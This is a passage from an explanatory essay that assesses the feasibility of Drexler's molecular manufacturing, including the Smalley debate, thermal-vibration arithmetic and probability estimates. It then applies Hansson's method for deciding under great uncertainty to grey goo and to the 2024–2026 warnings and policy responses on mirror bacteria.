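*It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, a 1997 article in MIT Technology Review, defended this kind of theory by comparing it with computing. Engineers knew about the electrical relay in the 1820s and the idea of a stored program soon afterwards, but they built relay computers only much later, because nobody yet had a good theory of computation. The comparison shows that theory can be useful, but the parts for a relay computer already existed, while those for molecular manufacturing do not. The article also put the products "a few decades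 away", but exploratory engineering does not support any particular date.

### Thermal vibration and the placing of a molecule

Atoms are never still, so one might expect a molecular tool to shake too much to place anything accurately. The size of the shaking follows from a standard formula, which Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, also uses:

σ² = kT / kₛ

Here σ is the typical (root-mean-square) displacement of the tool in one direction, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and kₛ is the stiffness of whatever holds the tool; the greater this stiffness, the smaller the displacement.

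At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, far less than the 440 or so of a single carbon–carbon bond. Then σ² is 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres, and σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose also that the reaction goes wrong if the tool is more than 0.1 nanometres off target, which is the precision Drexler specified and about two-thirds of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. To cause an error, the tool would have to stray by nearly five times its typical displacement, and the probability of this at any given moment is about one in a million.

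The result depends strongly on stiffness. Freitas gives typical displacements for diamond-like rods ten nanometres long, and the last column below shows the result for each at the same 0.1-nanometre tolerance.

| Width of rod | Typical thermal displacement | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 nm | 0.10 nm | About 1 in 3 |
| 0.5 nm | 0.02 nm | About 1 in 2 million |
| 1 nm | 0.01 nm | Less than 1 in 10²² |

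The thinnest rod is useless, but the thickest leaves a margin so wide that an engineer could be wrong about its stiffness by 30 per cent without much harm. Quantum uncertainty also displaces the tool, but according to the reference work AccessScience, thermal vibration is overwhelmingly more important for such parts at room temperature.

So Drexler was right that heat does not rule out accurate placement, and anyone with the formula can check this. But the calculation assumes that the rod exists, and it does not predict what two molecules will do once the tool has brought them together. His critics concentrated on these two points.

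### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He was also a leading advocate of government spending on nanotechnology. In September 2001 *Scientific American* published both his attack on assemblers and Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*.

Smalley argued that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to control every atom near the reaction site, with a separate finger for each. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because atoms that bonded to them would not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers".

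Drexler replied in an open letter, which Baum's feature printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that no proposal of his contained such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make a cell's proteins, do precise chemistry without gripping each atom, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours. An illustration beside the letters showed how a tool might release its load. The tool carries a reactive carbon group on a double bond and pushes it into a surface, where the group attaches. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees breaks half of the double bond, and pulling it away breaks the rest.

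Smalley was pleased that Drexler agreed with him about fingers, and he accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. He then asked where the factory would get its enzymes. In his view, enzymes work only in water, and chemistry in water can't produce silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley said, he was relying on a field that chemists had failed to discover for centuries.

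Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machines would position the reactants, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by reactions in solution or from vapour. In the last letter, Smalley compared positioning molecules to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He granted that a robot arm pressing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

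Drexler successfully answered the objection about fingers, since he hadn't proposed the machine Smalley was criticising. Smalley's claim about water was too strong. Vapour methods make diamond without water, and according to a later American review, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment either. But Drexler did not answer the question about the list of reactions. He cited theory and computer modelling, which predicted a million reliable steps a second, but he had no experiments to offer. Smalley offered no calculation showing that the list was short. He also wrote that Drexler, by failing to supply a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work, which is a poor argument. Only chemists trying the reactions one by one could have settled the matter.

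The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he first explained his ideas rigorously. The lack of a successful rebuttal is weaker evidence for a design when few qualified people have tried to refute it, as was the case here. Philip Moriarty, an experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) that it was hard to find nanoscientists who knew Drexler's work well, and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive criticism of it.

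Both men were also thinking about policy. Smalley feared that talk of dangerous assemblers would turn the public against nanotechnology, while Drexler feared that false assurances that assemblers were impossible would leave the United States unprepared. Drexler ended his open letter with Smalley's own observation that scientists who say something is possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who say it is impossible are probably wrong.

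### Warm, wet and sticky

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who wrote the Soft Machines blog, was a more careful critic. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004), he found no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate *Nanosystems* and thought its proposals did not obviously break physical laws, but he doubted that they were a practical way to build small machines.

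Jones's doubts come from the physics of soft matter, such as polymers and cell membranes. At the scale of a protein, the molecules in warm water constantly knock objects about, surfaces stick to each other, and the water resists motion as if it were thick syrup. A machine built like clockwork has to overcome these effects, while living cells make use of them. Random motion delivers a cell's parts, stickiness assembles them, and flexible molecules do work by changing shape. Jones could imagine an artificial nanotechnology that applied the cell's principles to synthetic materials, and he did not rule out approaches that nobody had yet thought of.

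Drexler's mature factories avoid the problem by working in a vacuum, and *Nanosystems* includes designs for the seals, pumps and molecular sorters needed to keep water and impurities out. But his preferred route to such a factory begins in water. He described the early machine to Open Philanthropy as a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules, moving in steps of about a nanometre. Thermal motion would prevent it from positioning small molecules accurately. By the formula above, a tool that thermal motion typically displaces by a nanometre has a stiffness of about 0.004 newtons per metre, roughly 1/2,400 of the stiffness of the arm in the worked example.

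Somebody would therefore have to use soft machines to build hard ones. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how to make that transition, although he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. This problem is more serious than any in Smalley's letters. Even if the calculations about a diamond arm are sound and the finished factory has a safety margin, someone still has to work out how to build the arm and the intermediate machines.

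The outermost carbon atoms of a very small diamond sphere can rearrange into graphite, which would ruin a bearing. Defenders of Drexler reply that hydrogen atoms attached to the surface prevent this. They point to adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond covered in hydrogen, which can be melted and recrystallised without turning into graphite. This is a good example, but it is only one small molecule, and designers would have to check the larger and stranger shapes of a factory's parts separately. Moriarty thought silicon more promising than diamond-like materials because large, flat silicon surfaces with few defects are easier to prepare.

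### The review of 2006

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, and Nordmann passed on a similar request for an academy report. British scientists had already written, in a Royal Society report that Open Philanthropy quotes, that they had "seen no evidence of the possibility" of such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But the report covered the subject in only two pages and cited little beyond the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper Drexler had co-written and a Harvard chemist's opinion.

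The American review was more thorough, although Congress had asked a different question, namely whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules jostle one another into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when water freezes. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) answered that it was feasible for both, since factories already used it. The council's committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturers could build complex systems with molecular precision.

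Simple self-assembly would not be enough for that, because it cannot correct errors and every added part brings another chance of one. For example, if one part in a million goes wrong, about 37 per cent of machines with a million parts will be perfect, but fewer than one in 20,000 machines with ten million parts will be. Cells and factories deal with this by removing bad components and restricting how parts can move. Drexler gave Smalley a similar answer, which was to use redundancy so that a product still works when some of its parts fail.

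The committee identified no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations, but did not accept them as a forecast. It wrote that the reaction cycles, error rates, speed and thermodynamic efficiency such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It said the same about the best research path to systems that would greatly outperform living cells, and it had no confidence in predictions of how complex or how perfect the products could be. Drexler could object that he had calculated minimum performance, not made a forecast. But if nobody can say what error rate is attainable, nobody can yet be confident of the minimum either. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which proved possible, and to studies of space elevators, which need cables that nobody can make. In 2006 there was no way to tell which comparison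 was closer.

The review called for scientists to look for research directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, define the basic experimental steps that mattered most for the long-term goal, and outline "proof-of-principle" studies that would be valuable in themselves, but it named no particular experiment. It also recommended funding investigators who could produce demonstrations linked to the abstract models. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called this "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC".

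This was sensible advice, but it was too vague for anyone to follow up. The committee could have proposed a specific target, such as a three-dimensional structure of a hundred atoms with every atom in its intended place, and a date to revisit the question. Without these, advocates could say the committee had endorsed experiments, sceptics could say it had declined to endorse the idea, and neither side had to change its mind as the years passed.

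According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research and development between 2001 and 2015. But Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards Drexler's vision in 2015, so if politicians thought they were investing in it, as The New Atlantis had claimed, they were mistaken.

### Putting a probability on it

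Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty, to decide whether the risks of molecular manufacturing deserved more of their time. The author disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. The interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but disagreed about which parts of the vision were realistic and when they might arrive. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The others expected it to take longer. Open Philanthropy reported no scientific consensus on feasibility and gave no probability. It concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk, and that policy research might be better postponed until there was more agreement.

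In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, divided the claim into parts and estimated their probabilities. Ribosomes already assemble small molecules into useful products, so molecular machines can do this. He gave a 50 per cent chance that fast, stiff, complex machines working in a vacuum are possible. If they are, he gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that they could make a wide range of excellent products cheaply and quickly, so the combined chance of something like Drexler's factory being possible is 5 to 25 per cent. For a broader class of technologies with similar powers, including ones less dependent on stiff parts, his estimate was 20 to 70 per cent.

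If the broader class is possible, his median date for its arrival was 2110. He also guessed that people had come perhaps a tenth of the way in the previous 35 years. At that pace the remaining nine-tenths would take another 315 years, so a date of 2110 requires progress to be about three and a half times faster. That speedup isn't absurd, since few people had worked on the problem directly, but it had not begun when he made the estimate.

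Snodin put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 4 to 5 per cent, and much of that came from artificial intelligence. He took a 16 per cent chance that AI would transform the world by 2040 on the scale of the industrial revolution. He multiplied this by a 50 per cent chance that the nanotechnology is possible and a 40 per cent chance that it would then follow before 2040:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.032

This gives about 3 per cent, to which he added 1 to 2 per cent for the nanotechnology arriving without such AI. Using the low and high ends of his feasibility range changes the 3 per cent to 1.3 or 4.5 per cent. Someone who gave transformative AI an even chance by 2040 would get 10 per cent with the same assumptions about chemistry. Snodin described his figures as "very made up and not stable", so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

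Snodin recommended a small response, with two or three people spending at least half their time on the subject within three years. They should watch for warning signs and lay foundations, while avoiding speeding the technology up. He expected development to be long and visible. Waiting does little harm if the warning comes early enough, as with the data-protection authority that could wait for a working mind-reader. But he thought AI might shorten the development period, which would leave less warning in the scenario that accounts for most of his probability estimate.

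### What experimenters have built

In 1989 researchers at IBM used the sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, moving them one at a time. Much of the work that followed also involved sliding atoms across a very cold, flat surface to which they were only weakly attached. Scientific American's *Plenty of Room Indeed* cautioned that being able to move atoms about on a prepared surface does not immediately bring a broader ability to build things. Even Richard Feynman, whose 1959 talk inspired Drexler, had warned that nobody can arrange atoms in chemically unstable ways.

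A few experiments went further and controlled strong bonds. The National Research Council described a team that in 2000 used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. A University of Illinois group removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, leaving a pattern that lasted at room temperature. Australian researchers used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. Moriarty described another case, in which a tip exchanged a tin atom for a silicon atom. So a tip can cause the intended reaction at the intended place. The list of such reactions was short, as Smalley had expected, but few people were trying to add to it.

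All this was very far from manufacturing. Moriarty said in 2014 that nobody had built a three-dimensional object the way Drexler described in *Nanosystems*, atom by atom, with control over each atom's path. Optimistically, he thought experimenters might make small particles this way in about 30 years, but by a method that could not be scaled up. In 2022 Snodin judged that atomic manipulation with microscopes had not improved very much since 1989. Speed is part of the difficulty. A single tip placing one atom per second would need about 10¹⁸ years to assemble a kilogram of carbon, whereas Drexler's factory would take three hours.

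Researchers have made more progress on the route through biology. Drexler's 1981 argument began with the ability to design proteins, which was then far off. Researchers can now do this, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But the argument also depended on using designed proteins to position other molecules for assembly, and Snodin reported in 2022 that nobody had demonstrated this. Moriarty described a further problem with self-assembly. The pieces must bind weakly at first, so that they can slide into place, and strongly afterwards, so that the product holds together. He also said that researchers had very little idea how to get from structures of 20 nanometres to structures of a millimetre.

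Drexler blames the slow progress on misconceptions about feasibility, which he thinks have prevented a coordinated effort. Jones blames the difficulty of the science, and points out that ordinary nanoscience has tested many of the relevant ideas under other names. We can't tell who is right, because nobody has funded the programme Drexler wanted. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years, less than 1 per cent of what Congress appropriated for nanotechnology up to 2015, would significantly enlarge the field. The decades without a nanofactory are therefore only weak evidence that one is impossible. They are much stronger evidence against predictions that one would arrive within a few decades, since those predictions depended on people choosing to fund the work as well as on the physics.

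## Acting on possible catastrophe from self-replicating machines and mirror bacteria

Drexler warned in 1986 that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". A hypothetical machine might weigh 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and copy itself every 10,000 seconds, roughly the doubling time Drexler calculated for his factory. After 100 doublings, which would take less than twelve days, the machines would weigh about 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the mass of all life on Earth.

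Yet some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, and by the same arithmetic a single one could produce that mass in a day and a half. Bacteria never do this because they run out of food and because viruses, predators and immune systems kill them. The danger of a replicator therefore depends more on what would stop it than on how fast it can double. In December 2024 a group of scientists considered what would stop mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and concluded that several of the usual checks might fail.

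Nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine or a mirror bacterium, and nobody can say how likely either is to cause a disaster. Governments and funders still had to decide whether to ban the research, pay for it or ignore the warnings.

### How a tiny probability can dominate a decision

Multiplying probability by loss, as in the calculation about mind-reading, gives strange results when the loss is enormous. If a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. A government following the rule would choose to halve that chance, which saves 4,000 lives on average, over a vaccination programme certain to save 3,000. If the chance is one in a billion, halving it saves only four lives on average, and the government should choose the vaccines. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance for something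 that has never happened, so the decision depends on a guess.

Counting future people makes this worse. If 10¹⁶ people might live after us, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and a large enough imagined disaster can outweigh every ordinary concern. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager is the extreme case. He argued that belief in God is worth any finite sacrifice, because an infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. But one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers for ever, and if both gods are possible, the expected value of belief is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

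One remedy is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a government using that threshold would allow 10,000 projects that each had a one-in-two-million chance of ending in catastrophe, and their combined risk would be about half a per cent. People also estimate small probabilities badly. Sven Ove Hansson's *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016) cites an influential 1975 report that predicted one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten, or one per 1,500. The report's engineers had working reactors to study, but nobody has a self-copying nanomachine.

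### Hansson's procedure for mere possibilities

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, points out that risk analysts can estimate the chance that a bomb explodes accidentally or that a known chemical causes cancer, but people lack probabilities for technologies that nobody has built. Often they also don't know which outcomes are possible or which experts to trust. Hansson calls this "great uncertainty". It applies to predicted benefits as well as dangers, and he noticed that both sides in the nanotechnology debate recognized the uncertainty in their opponents' predictions but played down the uncertainty in their own.

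In such conditions people often rely on what he calls a mere possibility argument. In the negative version, someone argues that A can lead to B, that B would be bad, and so nobody should do A. In the positive version, B would be good, so people should do A. These arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a new pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, the warning that it might be loaded is reason enough to stop, even though nobody has any evidence that it is. But it would be a mistake to stop research on devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ merely because they might prove toxic after many years, since they might also cure diseases better than present treatments.

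People can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war, so a rule against everything that might lead to disaster would forbid every action, and doing nothing as well. Hansson wanted a way to sort the arguments that deserve attention from the rest, and he eventually set it out in five steps:

1. Search for possibilities that point in different directions, good and bad.
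2. Have scientists examine them, so that they can refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply two symmetry tests, to find out whether some other possibility cancels the argument.
4. Judge how serious the surviving possibilities are, by considering whether they are new, whether the harm would have limits in space and time, and whether it would disturb a complex system that is in balance.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from various possible futures, and choose what one could defend in all of them.

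The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same technology. Hansson's example is a brain implant that someone could use to control a person's behaviour. Similar implants might let disabled people move their limbs again. If this benefit is at least as plausible as the harm, and achieving it is at least as urgent as avoiding the harm, the mere possibility of mind control is no reason to stop developing the implants.

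The test of alternative causes is whether the result is just as plausible without the technology. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could almost any useful technology, including whichever one was funded instead. Promoters said that nanotechnology might remove salt from seawater cheaply. Hansson replied that without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do this, biotechnology might be just as likely to do it.

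Hansson counts a benefit as "not less plausible" than a harm even when nobody can rank the two. This makes it easy to defeat a warning with an invented benefit. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete, although symmetry arguments may help people construct better arguments. That seems right. The tests are an easy way to discard bad arguments, but a poor basis for a final decision when better evidence is available.

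Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, observes that after a serious accident, companies seldom defend the deaths as an acceptable part of a policy that maximised total benefit. Instead, they say that they should have done more or that someone else was responsible. People thus abandon expected-value reasoning once a disaster they had included in the calculation happens. Hansson's simplified advice to risk managers is to make a decision "you can defend also if an accident happens".

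Even in hindsight, a decision should be judged by what people knew when they made it. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building can defend the expense even if no fire breaks out, because one could have. If there is a fire, he may regret not buying sprinklers, which cost much more, but he can defend that choice too if a fire was unlikely and buying them would have meant giving up other investments.

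Sometimes no option is fully defensible in every future. Hansson then recommends the option that is least indefensible at its worst. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements when someone judges it from future v. The decision-maker should choose the a with the smallest value of

max over v of f(a, v)

This looks like a rule to prepare for the worst outcome, but f measures how wrong the decision was and not how much harm followed, so probabilities can influence it. A person who ignored a warning with nothing behind it may have done no wrong even if the disaster happens. (If the disaster would leave nobody to look back, Hansson lets an imaginary evaluator with the same moral standards do it.)

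The symmetry tests deal well with arguments like Pascal's, which have equally plausible opposites. But Hansson gives no threshold for how much support a warning needs before it is wrong to ignore it. Someone still has to judge that, though his procedure makes the judgement of plausibility more orderly.

### Grey goo

In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy brought self-copying machines to wide attention and proposed giving up research that was too dangerous. Some environmental groups later called for a ban on nanotechnology. Slate's *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* objected that these groups wanted people to accept dystopian hypotheticals as predictions. It added that virtually all electronics already operated at scales below 100 nanometres and so counted as nanotechnology.

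The case for a general ban on nanotechnology is a mere possibility argument: nanotechnology can lead to grey goo, which would be catastrophic, so nobody should develop it. People also hoped that nanotechnology would bring cheap solar energy and tiny devices that attack cancer cells, but these hopes were just as speculative. The possible benefits don't defeat the argument by themselves, because preventing the end of life on Earth is more urgent than making solar power cheaper. The argument's weakness becomes clear only when someone examines the science.

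The Royal Society briefly discussed such machines in 2004 and found no published evidence that they were possible, but Drexler's own designs provide a better reason for doubt. His mature factory works in a vacuum, so a piece that escaped would be exposed to the conditions he had tried to exclude. To spread in the wild, a machine would also have to find energy, extract raw materials from soil or living tissue, and build all of its own parts. A manufacturer would gain nothing from these abilities, so someone would have to add them on purpose, presumably to make a weapon.

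Research on antibacterial coatings, computer chips and even desktop factories doesn't by itself lead to free-living replicators, so the possibility of grey goo is no reason to stop it. A rule against building replicators that can survive outdoors is much easier to justify, because such a machine has no obvious use that would outweigh the danger, and the same harm seems less likely to arise if nobody builds one.

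Grey goo scores highly on Hansson's criteria of seriousness because it would have no limits in space or time and would affect ecosystems. It is less clearly novel. *The Promise and Threat of Nanotechnology*, a philosophical paper, argues that almost all the issues people raise about nanotechnology, including runaway replicators, have already come up with other environmental threats. An invasive species, for example, is a replicator that has escaped the predators and diseases that once limited its numbers. Ecologists therefore know something about how runaway replication begins, although they haven't seen a case in which the replicator consumes everything.

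In hindsight, a general ban in the early 2000s would be hard to defend, because it would have stopped useful work on materials and electronics to prevent free-living replicators, which that work was not producing. Officials who only declined to fund such replicators could defend their decision whether or not the machines turned out to be possible. In practice, people turned to a more ordinary danger. According to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis, a broad consensus seemed to be forming only on the need to investigate how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. Researchers could test those particles in a laboratory, and manufacturers were already selling products that contained them.

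### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with all its other handed molecules. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists believe people will eventually be able to create one. They have good reason to, because the laws of chemistry work almost identically for mirror-image molecules. Every ordinary bacterium is therefore evidence that a mirror bacterium could function if it had suitable food. There is no comparable evidence for grey goo, since nobody has seen a dry, stiff machine that lives in the wild.

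The December 2024 warning came from an international group of 38 researchers, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). They published an article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, summarises their reasoning.

A mirror bacterium would start with a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. But the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and the organisms that eat them depend on recognising molecules by shape, and might not recognise mirror-image ones. If the bacterium found enough food, it could then spread with little to limit its growth. The immune systems of people, animals and plants also depend on molecular shape, so they might fail to respond properly, which could lead to severe or lethal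 infections in many species at once.

Most antibiotics are handed too, so the group expected them to have little or no effect on mirror bacteria. Mirror-image antibiotics would be much easier to make than a mirror bacterium, but antibiotics work far less well in a patient whose immune system isn't also fighting the infection. Drugs also wouldn't help wild plants and animals.

The group estimated that the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away and would require major technical advances and large investments. In a recommendation printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the group said that nobody should create these organisms, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work.

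*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some members of the group had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. This makes their warning more persuasive than most predictions about nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip had complained that promoters gained credibility when ethicists discussed their visions, but these scientists were giving up a research goal of their own. Their experience mostly qualifies them to judge whether a mirror cell is feasible. Their colleagues who study immunity and ecology are better qualified to judge the claims about infection and ecosystems.

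### Objections to the warning

Nobody has observed a complete mirror organism, so many of the group's claims are extrapolations. The Singapore commentary, which supports the warning, concedes that scientists can't confirm some of the worst possibilities without creating the organism. The Russian-language news site KZ24 reports in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* that, according to British scientific advisers, reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Many bacteria attach to a host or enter its cells using proteins that fit particular molecules, and a mirror-image protein might not fit.

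This objection is substantial, but it applies more to some routes of infection than others. A bacterium that reached the blood through a cut would not have to enter any cell to do harm, if it could feed on what was there. The amount of usable food is therefore one of the most important unknowns. Scientists can study parts of the problem without making a mirror organism, for example by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules. Such tests could make the warning more or less credible, but they can't settle how a living population would behave in soil or the sea.

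Another objection concerns freedom of research. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the signatories acknowledged that many breakthroughs in synthetic biology were unforeseen and depended on scientists being free to follow their interests, but they still asked their colleagues not to pursue this research. The appeal to unforeseen benefits is itself a positive mere possibility argument, and it does badly on the test of alternative causes, because unforeseen discoveries could come just as well from other research funded with the same money.

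Most of the foreseeable benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a mirror organism. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and mounts little immune response to them, so they can be used in long-lasting drugs. One example, from the Singapore commentary, is etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. The J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States, in its statement *Risks of mirror bacteria*, finds no application of the bacteria themselves that would offset the danger.

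The best counterargument is that a mirror bacterium might cheaply make substances that are otherwise too expensive to produce. Left-handed glucose, for example, was patented decades ago as a calorie-free sweetener but never reached the market because of its production cost. Still, the benefit of a cheap sweetener is small compared with the harm the group described, and even a valuable drug would substantially weaken their case only if it could not be made any other way.

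### Choosing what to forbid

The case against creating mirror bacteria thus passes both symmetry tests. The bacteria also meet all of Hansson's criteria of seriousness, since they would be new to Earth, could reproduce and spread without obvious limit, and could disturb ecosystems and the balance between bodies and microbes. Meeting these criteria shows that the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, but not that it is likely.

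For the last step, suppose a government in 2026 compares three policies and scores each from 0 (fully defensible) to 10 (indefensible). The scores are illustrative and are based on what people knew in 2026.

| Policy | If mirror bacteria would be dangerous | If they would be harmless | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the creation of mirror bacteria | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Forbid mirror bacteria but allow mirror molecules | 1 | 2 | 2 |
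| Forbid all research on mirror biology | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Funding the bacteria scores 3 even in the harmless future, because the government would have taken a grave risk without knowing it would turn out well. Forbidding all the research scores badly in both futures because patients would lose useful medicines. Under Hansson's rule, the narrow ban is the best choice, even if the scores change moderately. This comparison doesn't require a probability, although the first score would be much lower if no evidence supported the warning.

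The narrow ban would no longer rank first if its score in the dangerous future rose above 6. That could happen if research on mirror molecules made it much easier to build the organism in defiance of the ban. The most important practical dispute is therefore how early in the research restrictions should begin, and the Singapore commentary reports no consensus on this. The institute's statement says that work on mirror molecules "does not directly enable the creation of mirror bacteria" and should continue, but it also recommends more oversight of enabling technologies and raw materials. TSL, a plant-science laboratory in Norwich whose scientists advised on the risk to plants, argues against restricting research on synthetic cells, which is a separate field.

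These positions are compatible for now, but may not remain so. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was neither a mirror cell nor alive in the usual sense. The commentary cites it as a sign that biologists are learning to combine molecular parts into more lifelike systems. It also mentions a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium. The commentary proposes increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. This is more sensible than a single threshold, which would be too strict for most of today's work or too late for the dangerous work. But somebody would have to decide what counts as closer, and the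 scientists best able to do that may be the ones whose projects are under review.

### What funders and governments did

The *Biologist* article reported that several American funders had confirmed they would not support research aimed at creating mirror life. The group's members did not believe anyone was actively trying to create mirror bacteria. They organised further discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The Sloan Foundation lists a grant to the fund in *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*.

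Official bodies followed in 2026, according to the Singapore commentary. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee wanted a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. In July the United States barred federal funding for making mirror organisms, when it added such work to the gain-of-function research it considers dangerous. The same month, according to KZ24, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. A conference in Singapore discussed the problem at the end of September.

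None of this is a binding worldwide ban, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded laboratories. A country that abstains is still at risk if a laboratory elsewhere goes ahead, because the organism would spread across borders. But each refusal reduces the money and expertise available, and agreement is much easier to reach while no company or patient depends on the organism. Collingridge recognised the advantage of acting early but thought that people usually lacked the knowledge to use it. In this case, biologists could base their predictions on what they already knew about bacteria, viruses and immunity.

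John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes him but adds that preventing its creation is proving harder than one might think. One way to check progress is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*, which invites forecasts on whether any such funder will restrict mirror biology research, or require oversight of it, by 31 December 2030.

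### Precaution against credible threats

Many governments would justify such measures with the precautionary principle, which allows them to act against a serious threat before the science is certain. Under a French law of 1995, for example, a lack of certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an economically acceptable cost, against serious and irreversible environmental damage.

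Without some limit, the principle would apply to anything someone could imagine. The ethicists John Weckert and James Moor therefore restricted it to "credible" threats. Roache objected that this could make the principle less cautious than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be harmful enough.

Her objection is correct if "credible" means "sufficiently probable". A government that treats threats as credible only if their probability is at least 1 per cent would prepare for a 2 per cent chance of losing €1 billion (an expected loss of €20 million) but ignore a 0.5 per cent chance of losing €100 billion (an expected loss of €500 million).

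The restriction works better if "credible" means that someone can explain how the harm would come about and support the explanation with evidence. A large asteroid strike is credible in this sense, although very improbable in any given year, because astronomers understand very well how it could happen. Mirror bacteria would also count because biologists can explain which defences might fail and why, whereas a nanomachine that consumes the biosphere would not, at least until somebody explained how it could feed itself. This definition avoids most of Roache's objection and prevents people from inflating a baseless fear by imagining a larger loss. Deciding how much a government should spend on a credible but very improbable threat still requires some comparison of costs and benefits.

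### Treating catastrophe as certain

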